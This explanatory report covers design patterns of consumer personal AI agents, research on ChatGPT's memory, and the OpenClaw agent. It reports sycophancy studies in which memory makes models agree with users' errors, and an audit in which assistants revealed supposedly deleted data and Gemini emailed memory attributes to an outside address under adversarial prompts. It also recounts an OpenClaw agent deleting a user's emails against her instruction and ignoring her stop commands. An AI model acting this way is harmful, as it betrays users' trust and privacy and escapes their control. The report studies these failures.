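# Design patterns of consumer personal AI agents: persistence, goal tracking, smart defaults and progressive disclosure

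## What a personal AI agent is, and four ways of making one usable

A personal AI agent is an AI assistant that acts for one person across their apps and accounts, often over weeks or months. It can read mail, compare prices, fill in forms and pay bills, and it can keep working after the user closes the app. Several technology companies began offering personal agents to the public in 2026. Most of their intended users cannot program, so much depends on the design: what the agent remembers, how it keeps track of a task, what it does when the user hasn't stated a preference, and how much it shows at once.

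An agent most resembles a chatbot, which takes in a message and returns text, leaving the user to act on it. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) illustrates the difference with email. A chatbot helps word a message, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Both contain a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. The agent's additional abilities come from ordinary software around the model.

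That software gives the model tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search or a click in a browser. The model writes a request for a tool in a fixed format, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the job is finished or something blocks it. To work on the user's behalf, the agent also needs access to accounts. Many services grant this through OAuth, a standard that lets a program in without the user's password. The service issues a token whose "scope" sets what the program may read or change.

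Two more parts, stored state and triggers, let an agent carry work on over time. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the software stores notes about the user and about unfinished work, and gives the model the relevant ones later. A trigger is an event that starts the loop, such as a message from the user, a set hour or an incoming email. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, an overview for software builders, points out that nothing has to run in between, because stored state and a trigger are enough to resume the work. So an agent advertised as always on may be idle for most of the day.

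### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to book a dentist's appointment for some time in the next two weeks. The message is the trigger. The software combines the request, the list of tools and stored notes, including the name of the user's dental practice and a preference for afternoons. The model requests the user's calendar, and the software fetches it with the token. Then the model requests the practice's booking page and reads the open slots.

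To choose among the slots, the agent has to treat different kinds of information differently. AI Engineer distinguishes these kinds with a meeting example that also applies here. The length of the appointment is a fact, and an existing commitment rules a slot out. The user's preference for afternoons only ranks the slots that remain. If the user adds that a morning would be fine this time, that overrides the preference for this booking but doesn't delete it.

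Suppose the best slot is Thursday at three. Booking it is a commitment that may carry a cancellation fee, so the software pauses the loop and shows an approval prompt, where the user can allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Once the user allows the booking, the agent submits the form, adds the appointment to the calendar and saves a note that the practice hasn't confirmed it yet.

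The next day, the practice emails to say that Thursday is gone and offers Friday, which starts the loop again. The user approved Thursday, and according to AI Engineer an approval should hold only for the particular action the user reviewed, so the agent has to ask again. Meanwhile, the user may have moved the calendar entry by hand. Google's calendar service can catch this conflict because each version of an event carries a tag, and the service can reject a change that cites an outdated one. The agent can then tell that somebody edited the entry, but not why. The user may have found another dentist. Much of what can go wrong with a personal agent happens in these pauses, when its saved notes go out of date.

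### The four patterns

A programmer could write the notes, limits and approval rules for the dentist's appointment by hand, but other people need the product to supply them. Products can do this mostly through four design patterns (reusable answers to a recurring design problem).

Persistence means carrying information, instructions or unfinished work from one conversation to the next. It spares people from repeating themselves, so a user who named their dental practice last spring can now just write "the dentist". But an agent may remember that someone prefers afternoons without knowing whether they still want the appointment, and knowing both would not give it permission to book.

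Goal tracking means recording what a user wants to achieve, breaking it into steps and following progress over time. It is meant for people who lose track of their goals. The agent notes that the user wants a check-up this month, lists the steps from finding a slot to getting the confirmation, and brings it up again if the practice has not answered by Monday. Meta sells its agent Muse partly on this ability, promising in *Introducing Muse* that it "turns long-term goals into action plans".

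A default is what happens if the user chooses nothing, and a smart default is one the system sets for a particular user or situation, based on what it knows or infers. Smart defaults help people who face too many settings. For an appointment, the agent proposes the usual practice, an afternoon slot and a reminder the evening before, and the user changes only what is wrong. But the system can infer the wrong thing. In one published example, Calendar Apprentice, a research program that Tom Mitchell and colleagues described in 1994, suggested 60 minutes for a meeting. The user changed it to 30, and the program used the change as a training example. One correction isn't enough to tell whether the user wants shorter meetings from now on or had an unusual meeting that day.

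Progressive disclosure means first showing the few functions or facts most people need, and showing the rest on request or as needed. It helps users who don't know what they can ask for. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, calls not knowing where to begin the "blank page" problem, and adds that someone who can ask for anything may be overwhelmed and ask for nothing. After booking the dentist appointment, the agent might show one button to move it, another to add a reminder, and a third that opens its other functions. Designers who use this pattern also decide what people will overlook, since many users will never see a cancellation fee that is shown only after pressing the third button.

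Finished products combine these patterns. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, another of the 2026 agents, shows a sample exchange with a business owner who is opening a new location. The agent has built a 41-item checklist from the last two openings. It reports that 33 items are done or on track, that it is watching seven, and that one, a health permit, needs the owner's attention today. The form is already filled in, and the owner can approve the $640 fee or postpone it. Building the list from earlier openings combines persistence with a smart default, the tally is goal tracking, and showing one item out of 41 is progressive disclosure. Because this is advertising, it is evidence of what the designers intended but not of how often the agent achieves it. The example also shows a tradeoff, since the owner reviews only one item, trusts the agent with the other 40, and has eight minutes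 before the payment request expires.

### From research assistants to consumer products

Researchers were working on these problems long before conversational language models existed. In 2003 the research institute SRI began leading CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, a five-year project within a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to AI Engineer, CALO covered interrelated office duties, including managing tasks, keeping scheduling commitments and preparing information. A 2007 paper by Karen Myers and colleagues described a related assistant, PExA, which combined keeping track of a person's commitments and workload with planning and carrying out the tasks themselves. Goal tracking in today's products descends from the distinction between these two jobs.

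Voice assistants brought the idea of a personal agent to a mass audience in a much reduced form. SRI spun off a company called Siri in 2007, Apple bought it in April 2010, and the Siri voice assistant reached the iPhone in October 2011. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, counts Microsoft's Cortana among a series of disappointments that began with Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video and included the animated paperclip Clippy. Siegler, an investor and blogger, mainly blames the technology, saying such products could manage a demonstration or two but broke down almost everywhere else.

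Language models removed much of that obstacle, and companies then added the other parts one at a time. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show this sequence for its assistant Claude. Anthropic began giving paying subscribers memory in October 2025 and added recurring browser tasks in November. In February 2026 it added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its tool for longer jobs, and in July it let them run even when none of the user's devices were online. Duet followed in October, with the existing Claude app's memory and connected apps available from the first message. Hobbyists had already built something similar for themselves. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes a consultant in Bengaluru who uses the open-source agent OpenClaw to summarise email and is building a module to track grocery expiry dates.

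Google started early among the large companies, and began rolling out its agent, Gemini Spark, a few months before July 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you and is faster*). By 24 July, Spark was open to subscribers of Google's AI Pro plan in the United States and of the more expensive AI Ultra plan worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). Google also extended it to Pro subscribers in India (Kanchwala, *Google Rolls Out Gemini Spark In India*). In October, Google started to merge Spark into the main Gemini chat (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*).

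Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, through its own app and WhatsApp. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) called it the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone", though it launched in only one country, and announced its arrival in the EU on 7 December. OpenAI unveiled its agents, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps. Dots were first available on the Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

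Claude Duet has been in research preview since 21 October for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, who join through a waiting list. On 1 September, according to Siegler, Apple was "on the verge of launching" an agent-like Siri AI. Spark, dots and Duet all went to paying subscribers first, so early impressions come from people who already used AI enough to pay for it. It is harder to judge how well the same designs suit hesitant beginners.

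In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published guidelines for human-AI interaction. Microsoft advises designers to maintain short-term memory that users can refer back to, to personalise a product by learning from users' actions over time, to make unwanted help easy to dismiss, and to let people "globally customize what the AI system monitors and how it behaves". The advice on memory anticipates persistence, and the advice on learning anticipates smart defaults. But a personal agent's memory may last for months, and dismissing unwanted help does not recall an email the agent has already sent. Software that acts for a user also needs rules about when it has permission to act and how its mistakes are repaired, which these four pieces of advice do not provide.

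### Reliance, autonomy and oversight

A design pattern can make an agent pleasant to use and still leave its user worse off in different ways. For example, an agent might book reliably but steer every booking towards the same few businesses, and it might keep a perfect log but nobody reads it.

A user can rely on an agent too much or too little. Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output or action when one's own judgment, or a check, would have done better, as when a user believes the agent's report that the practice is full but a phone call would have turned up a cancellation. A user who rechecks every slot relies on the agent too little and saves no time. AI Engineer proposes weighing the work an agent removes against the work it adds in setup, review and correction. It cites a short field study of goal assistance in which duplicated logging and wrong context created work for users.

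An agent that learns from what people accept is learning partly from its own suggestions, which raises doubts about whether the choices are still the user's own. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this feedback loop for recommendation systems in 2018. They found that systems that learned from behaviour their recommendations had already shaped could make people's consumption more alike without serving them any better. The simulation cannot show how large the effect would be in a personal agent, but the same mechanism applies directly. For example, if someone accepts the first tolerable dentist because searching is tedious, the agent may record that choice as a preference.

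Whether users can see, stop and undo what an agent does depends partly on an audit trail, a record they can read of what the agent has done and plans to do. It also depends on the action, since a patient can cancel an appointment but cannot unsend a medical history. Even when these controls exist, people may not use them. In a study published in 2022, Malkin, Wagner and Egelman had 23 pairs of participants try a simulated voice assistant that spoke up without being asked. Some participants misunderstood what their permissions covered or assumed that standing rules would expire on their own, and only a minority opened the review feature during the sessions.

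## ChatGPT's memory: what an assistant keeps about its user

Memory, the stored information about a user that an assistant can bring into later conversations, is the most familiar form of persistence. ChatGPT has had it since 2024. OpenAI has rebuilt it twice since then, each time automating more of the record-keeping. The company's public notes on these changes let us trace what users could see, correct and delete at each stage.

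### From saved notes to a background summary

The first version of ChatGPT's memory kept a list of short notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user could tell ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". If a parent mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later put one on a birthday card. A small share of users tried the feature in February 2024, and by September it had reached both free and paying users. These saved memories went out of date. They also missed a lot because, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains, ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July.

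On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT also began to draw on all of a user's past chats. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" went through the chat history and selected what to carry forward, without the user having to ask. Subscribers got this first, and free users got a lighter version in June that used only recent conversations. The software developer Willison (2025) objected to the change in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*.

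OpenAI released the present version on 4 June 2026, according to *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026). This version builds on dreaming and presents the results as a written summary, which users can correct. Users can also choose which topics ChatGPT should bring up, which matters more with agents that start conversations, such as OpenAI's dots. By October, OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, also listed files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources memory can use, depending on the user's plan and region.

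| Version | What ChatGPT could use | Starting setting | What the user could see | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Saved notes | On | The full list, and from September a "Memory updated" notice | Delete one note or all of them, or turn memory off |
| 2025 | Saved notes and past chats | On, unless the user had already turned memory off | The list of notes; for the rest, the user could ask ChatGPT | As before, with a separate switch for past chats |
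| 2026 | The same, plus files and connected apps | On for consumers, off in workspaces for regulated data | A partial summary, and the sources behind some answers | Correct the summary, delete sources, or return to the older list |

Deleting a fact has become harder as ChatGPT has drawn on more sources. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a fact up but doesn't delete it, so a user who hears no more about the subject could easily believe the information is gone. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and every file or app that contains it. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

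Users also write very little of this record themselves. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users' accounts and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. Similarly, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) traces only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates to a direct command. Yet one OpenAI help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The 2024 announcement was more accurate because it mentioned both requested and automatic memories.

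Dash judged that 84% of ChatGPT's memories were based directly on what the user had said. But 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Users may not want the assistant to keep a record of their temperament, even if it is based entirely on what they said.

### How a remark becomes a memory

The details of ChatGPT's memory system are not public, but research systems show the steps. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a system that combines memory with a persistent user profile. For example, a user of such a system might ask for quick dinners in March and add that they have stopped eating meat.

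To decide what to keep, the software first has a language model condense the conversation into a short summary after every exchange, here "The user is vegetarian". It then stores the summary with the date, a few topic tags and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning so that a program can measure how close it is to other texts. Commercial assistants differ in when they extract memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT as an example of extraction after each turn and Claude as an example of extraction at the end of a session.

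In the next step, merging, Westhäußer and colleagues link each new memory to the five most closely related old ones, and saving it triggers an update of those five. An older note that the user loves steakhouses should change at this point. A separate model fills in the user profile, which starts as a form with empty categories for age, interests, personality traits and preferred tone. The profile gives the assistant a stable description of the user alongside the memories of particular episodes.

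In June the user asks for a restaurant for a birthday. The software compares the request with the stored embeddings, and the tags help it connect "birthday dinner" with a note about diet. It then places the selected entries in the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. Many current assistants use a simpler method, according to Pulipaka and colleagues, and insert the whole set of memories at the start of each conversation. Either way, the model receives "The user is vegetarian" along with the question and can suggest a suitable restaurant without the user having to mention their diet again.

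*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this last stage as *y = G(q, R(q))*, where *q* is the request, *R(q)* is the set of memories the software retrieves for it, *G* is the model and *y* is the answer. The formula has no term for whether a memory should influence the answer, so the model has to infer that from the text it receives.

By September the entry is wrong. The user began eating fish in August, on a doctor's advice, and never mentioned it to the assistant. They ask for a week of high-protein meals and get lentils and tofu. Every step has worked as designed: the note is faithful to what the user said in March, and it is relevant to the question. (An agent in the middle of a long task can fail in the opposite way, by losing an instruction that still applies, as OpenClaw did.)

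The 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory can update stale entries. In OpenAI's example, dreaming changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip ends. A diet is harder to update because, unlike a trip, it has no dates. If the user had complained in August about some dry salmon, the software would have had to determine whether the diet had changed or the user had cooked for a guest. Xiang and colleagues test whether an assistant follows the newer of two preferences, but the change appears in the conversation, so the test doesn't cover changes the user never mentioned, which an assistant can't detect by reading old chats.

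### What five assistants stored and revealed

A user who suspects a wrong entry can check the memory page, but that helps only if the page shows the entry. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether it does, using free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, from home address to medical history. The values were plausible but rare, so an assistant was unlikely to produce them from general knowledge.

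In June and July 2026, a program typed the invented users' conversations into the five services. The users revealed their details during ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the memory. They recorded what the memory page showed and asked the assistant about each attribute by name. In another round, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. The audit took about 3,800 conversations, including all its variations.

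ChatGPT retained the largest share of the attributes (80.7%) and Claude the smallest (31.3%). ChatGPT retained 91% of the health attributes, although OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asked. By the middle of 2026, that steering had little visible effect, at least on these accounts.

| Assistant | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes revealed by specific questions | Answers that revealed an attribute after full deletion |
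|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | none | 30.1% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | none | 34.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 15.4% |

On average, specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page did. OpenAI states that the summary omits some details, so part of ChatGPT's gap is by design, but users still cannot correct an entry they don't know about. Asking ChatGPT a general question, "What do you remember about me?", revealed only 31.3% of the attributes. Claude's memory page showed as much as specific questions revealed, which suggests that the gap is avoidable.

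The figures on deletion are harder to interpret. They average results from several kinds of questioning, some designed to trick the assistant into answering. Deletion also takes time to spread through a company's systems, so a 48-hour wait may have been too short. An assistant could also guess an attribute such as gender. ChatGPT is unlikely to have guessed the approval of an H-1B work visa or a history of ulcerative colitis, though, and Jarin and colleagues report that it produced both after deletion.

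They also pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this", as a forwarded email might. Copilot then stored 65.1% of the attributes, up from 39.8%, and Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%. This resembles prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a page or message for an instruction, but it can happen without anyone intending harm.

The email test is the most worrying one for personal agents, because an agent that remembers too much can pass the information to others, whereas a chatbot with the same memory embarrasses its user in private. Gemini could send messages by itself, and when given prompts designed to draw out memories, it sent 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside address at least once. This shows that a leak is possible, but not how often one occurs in normal use. The other four assistants didn't complete such tasks on their own, so they couldn't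 be compared with Gemini on this test. Two invented people on free accounts are also a narrow basis for ranking companies.

### When memory makes a model agree

A memory can distort an answer even when it is accurate and the user can see it. Language models tend to agree with their users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy, and a stored profile gives them more of the user's views to agree with.

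Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, averaging 90 queries each. A model then summarized each student's conversations in a memory profile. The researchers put ten personal dilemmas to five models, with and without the profile. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was at fault.

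With no memory, the models excused the person in 30% to 73% of answers. Adding the profile raised that share by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

Giving the first three models the students' full conversations instead of the profile raised the rate much less, by 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama, the conversations had the larger effect, raising the rate by 25 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the facts about the student. They also built the memory themselves, so the figures don't carry over directly to ChatGPT.

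Compression seems to be another part of the explanation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception about science or medicine, or a dubious moral rule. Three commercial memory systems turned these conversations into notes. The researchers then asked five models questions for which the user's belief suggested a wrong answer. To isolate the effect of memory, they looked only at questions a model had answered correctly with no background and counted how often it switched to the user's error.

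On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it could read the full old conversation and in 41.2% when it had notes from Mem0, one of the three systems. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. Mem0's notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection, so a belief the assistant had disputed later appeared as a plain fact about the user. When the simulated user had accepted the correction, the switching rate on moral questions with Mem0's notes fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Users who leave a disagreement with an assistant unresolved are therefore the most exposed.

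Memories other than notes can also lead a model to wrong answers. Xiang and colleagues placed a single misleading memory before factual questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the wrong answer it suggested 52.3% of the time, up from 24.3% without the memory. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, whole past dialogues also cut accuracy on factual questions, from 49.1% to 30.6%. Keeping the full conversation therefore protects some models better than others.

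Pulipaka and colleagues ran 200 sycophancy cases on 18 models and found a median failure rate of about 97%. That rate is much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversations, because the researchers searched for cases that would trip models up and counted a case as failed if even one of a model's three answers went wrong. The result does show that almost every model has this weakness, though companies have released newer models since these four experiments.

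The experiments measured what models wrote, not what people did afterwards. An excuse from an assistant that knows the user well might be more persuasive than one from an assistant that doesn't, and memory would then encourage overreliance. But it might equally sound like flattery. Jain and colleagues leave the effects on users' self-image and behaviour to later research.

### What personalisation gains

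Memory spares people from repeating themselves. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, and reports that the 2026 version improves on earlier ones in all three. In one published example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the user's camera housing and one of their flashes, and warns that the trigger won't work fully with the other flash.

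Other measurements show that models can use stored memories. In 100 cases where a good answer depended on a memory, Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of 16.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2%. Bensal and colleagues reversed their main experiment by giving the simulated users correct beliefs. With Mem0's notes, a model corrected 86.7% of its wrong answers to moral questions, compared with 72.3% with the full conversation, though the margins of error overlap. Both experiments show the same pull towards the user's opinion, which helps when the user is right.

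These tests score a model on using a fact, which doesn't show that the fact helped anyone. Memory might lead a person to a better flash trigger, or it might only save them two messages in finding the same one. Westhäußer and colleagues tested on three public datasets and also ran a five-day pilot with users, but they present the pilot only as an early indication of how personal the system feels. The evidence on harm is similarly limited because it also consists mostly of models' answers. So far, it is easier to say that memory makes an assistant more convenient and agreeable than to say how much better or worse off it leaves users.

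### Remedies

ChatGPT's visible memory entries and notices are already widely used, but that does not show how well they work. OpenAI added the "Memory updated" notice in response to feedback from its first test, but gives no figures on how many people read it or corrected an entry. Most users may ignore a memory page, as most participants ignored the review feature in Malkin, Wagner and Egelman's voice-assistant study. The newer "Sources" link beneath an answer seems better placed because it appears when a memory has just had an effect, though it may not show everything that shaped the answer.

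Researchers have suggested stronger versions. Jarin and colleagues propose a notice, shown when information is stored, that gives its category, purpose and expected retention period, with consent or a PIN required for sensitive categories. Dash presents a tool called Attribution Shield, which warns users of sensitive inferences and suggests another wording for the request. Jain and colleagues propose pinning the profile to the top of the chat and letting users set how much the chat is personalised. The first and third proposals have not been tested with users. They would also interrupt people often, because the software writes so many memories by itself.

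Keeping separate memories for separate purposes addresses a different problem, in which facts from one part of a user's life appear in answers about another. In cases that Pulipaka and colleagues designed to provoke this, the median model did it 53% of the time, most often when memories about education appeared in answers about health. ChatGPT now has a project-only memory, which keeps the chats in a project separate from all others, and temporary chats, which never add to memory. Both require the user to decide in advance what to keep separate. They also make users repeat some of the information that memory was supposed to save them from repeating.

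Software can try to draw the boundary instead, by using only memories that closely resemble the request. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on models, raising the required similarity from 0 to 60% cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14% and leakage between topics from 50% to zero. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the strictest filter was nearly equivalent to having no memory. Letting a second model choose the memories cut leakage to 31% and reduced useful recall only slightly, but it left sycophancy almost unchanged, presumably because a user's opinion on a subject looks relevant to a question about it.

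The obvious remedy for stale facts is to let them expire. ChatGPT does a form of this when it rewrites dated plans, and OpenAI reports a "substantial lift" on its own test questions, though these too involve models rather than users. An undated fact, such as a diet, would need a cruder method, perhaps asking the user after six months whether it still holds. That would have caught the September mistake, but it would also bother every vegetarian whose diet hadn't changed. Neither Bensal and colleagues nor Pulipaka and colleagues tested such a time limit.

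The most promising experimental result requires nothing from the user. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of about the same length that recorded both speakers, so that the assistant's objections survived. On moral questions, the model then switched to the user's error 12.8% of the time, down from 41.0%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. Warning the model that memories may contain misconceptions reduced switching less, to 26.5%, and slightly lowered recall accuracy. The researchers built no way to reconcile a new summary with an old one, which is a serious gap. A system like this would keep both the March diet and the August fish, and the model would have to choose between them.

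## OpenClaw: an agent that keeps working between conversations

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. It can start work while its owner is asleep, whereas ChatGPT's memory matters mainly once the user opens a conversation. OpenClaw keeps its instructions and memories in text files that the owner can read and edit. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta researcher's email after apparently losing her instruction to wait for permission.

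Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in late November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January it was called Clawdbot, a name inspired by Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic made a trademark complaint, so Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot and three days later to OpenClaw. Interest jumped at about the same time, helped by Moltbook, a new social network for AI agents. Willison (2026) noted that by 15 February OpenClaw had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention rather than use. That same week, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project. In March the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies and banks, partly because it feared that data could be deleted or leaked.

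### What stays on and what gets saved

OpenClaw sends text to a separate language model, such as Claude or a GPT model, and acts on the reply. The Gateway, a background program on the user's machine, stays on. According to *Core Concepts*, an unofficial guide from ClawDocs, the Gateway runs the conversations, tools, chat connections and schedules. OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal, iMessage and other services, so the user can write to the agent in an app they already use.

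Each agent has a folder of plain-text files called its workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists what each file is for. AGENTS.md holds the working rules, SOUL.md the agent's persona and boundaries, and USER.md the owner's preferences and current projects. The software gives the model all three at the start of every session (a separate run of conversation). MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and OpenClaw advises loading it only in private sessions so personal details don't come up in a group chat. Dated files hold notes on each day's events, and the agent searches them when it needs to.

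The default rules in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* include this note to the model: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." They also require the agent to write down lessons and mistakes. A nightly process called dreaming, on by default, moves durable facts from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. OpenAI has a process of the same name.

Messages, incoming emails and scheduled jobs can all start an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw became known for its "heartbeat", which wakes the model every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a code that stops the Gateway from sending a message. The agent originally read its checklist from a file called HEARTBEAT.md. By November 2026 the developers had retired that file and turned the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which the owner can edit or delete,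 as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains.

A check every half hour comes to 48 a day. If each took 20 seconds, the model would run for 16 minutes a day. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of research on such systems, defines an always-on agent by the state it carries forward rather than by whether it runs continuously. Some recurring jobs don't need a model. If a job only compares one number, such as how full a disk is, with a limit, OpenClaw can offer to replace the model with a short script once the script's results match those of enough past runs.

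The scheduler, however, has to be running when a job comes due. Scheduled tasks in Anthropic's Cowork at first ran only while the user's computer was awake and the desktop app was open, as Willison pointed out at the time. If a task came due while the laptop was asleep, Cowork ran it when the laptop woke. OpenClaw depends on its host in the same way, so some owners keep a small computer switched on for it or rent a server.

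### One overnight task

If a user asks OpenClaw on several mornings to summarise whatever arrived overnight, then under the stock guidance, the model should offer to schedule the job. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the agent first restates the job in a plain sentence that gives the time, the task and where the summary will appear. The user confirms that sentence and never has to read the scheduling code. The agent then creates the job and runs it once immediately so the user sees real output. If the test fails, the agent removes the job.

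The new job is active from the start because the scheduler reports failures only for active jobs. If the job were paused until the user approved the test, and the approval never came, it would not run and nobody would be notified.

The model does no work on this job until seven. The Gateway stores the schedule in a database, so the job survives an overnight restart of the computer if the Gateway is running again by then. At seven, the Gateway opens a new session and gives the model the job's instruction and the workspace rules. The model requests the new emails, the Gateway fetches them, and the loop continues until the summary is ready. If the model replies only that it is "on it", the Gateway prompts it once more for the result.

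The Gateway then posts the summary to the chat and records the run. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* distinguishes between completing the work and delivering the message, so that a user who receives nothing can tell which one failed.

If the Gateway crashes partway through a run, it marks the run as interrupted after restarting. If the run had not yet delivered anything, the Gateway retries it once and prompts the agent to check what it has already done. OpenClaw does not guarantee that each action happens exactly once, so a job that pays invoices might pay one twice. This hardly matters for a job that only writes a summary.

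### The deleted email

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. For weeks she had an OpenClaw agent sort a small test inbox, and it worked well. She then connected her real inbox and wrote, "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she ended the message by telling the agent not to act until she said so.

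The agent began deleting emails. Yue's screenshot, which Willison describes, shows it posting commands to the chat as it ran them. One, labelled a "nuclear option", was to trash every inbox message from before 15 February that was not on a keep list. At six in the evening Yue asked the agent what it was doing, then repeatedly told it to stop, without effect. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended its processes.

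Yue described the incident on X on 23 February. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry records only an attempt to delete them. The public accounts are based on Yue's own posts, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation.

According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier text in a full context window with a shorter summary, and the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. The screenshot fits her explanation. The agent still had a keep list, so it had retained much of the sorting task, but it ignored the condition attached to it.

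Another user on X suggested that standing instructions to be proactive were to blame. Yue replied that she had deleted all such lines she could find but might have missed something. The suggestion is plausible, since OpenClaw's stock rules still had a section headed "Be Proactive" in July 2026. OpenClaw saves its summaries in the session transcript, so the transcript on Yue's machine could show whether the summary kept the order. Without that transcript, compaction remains the most likely cause, but it is unconfirmed.

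Afterwards the agent apologised, promised that it would not happen again, and saved a rule to memory that it must show its plan and get explicit approval before executing it. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. The new rule was stored in a better place than the old one, because OpenClaw loads its memory files again in later sessions. But the rule was still an instruction that the model could fail to follow, and the agent's promise was no additional safeguard.

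### How a summary loses a rule

OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how the agent summarises the older part of a conversation and keeps the recent messages word for word. The full history stays on disk but is no longer sent to the model. This compaction is automatic and, by default, silent.

Success on a small inbox is weak evidence of success on a large one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words, not the access tokens that open accounts). The software compacts when the window is 90% full, the default in Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, a guide to another agent system. The workspace files take up 10,000 tokens, each email 600, and an instruction like Yue's about 25.

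The context window reaches 180,000 tokens after about 283 emails. The software keeps the latest 20,000 tokens of conversation and condenses the older 150,000 into a 2,000-token summary, a ratio of 75 to 1. If it condensed everything evenly, the user's instruction would shrink to a third of a token. The summary will include the instruction only if the model writing it prioritises the instruction over the surrounding emails.

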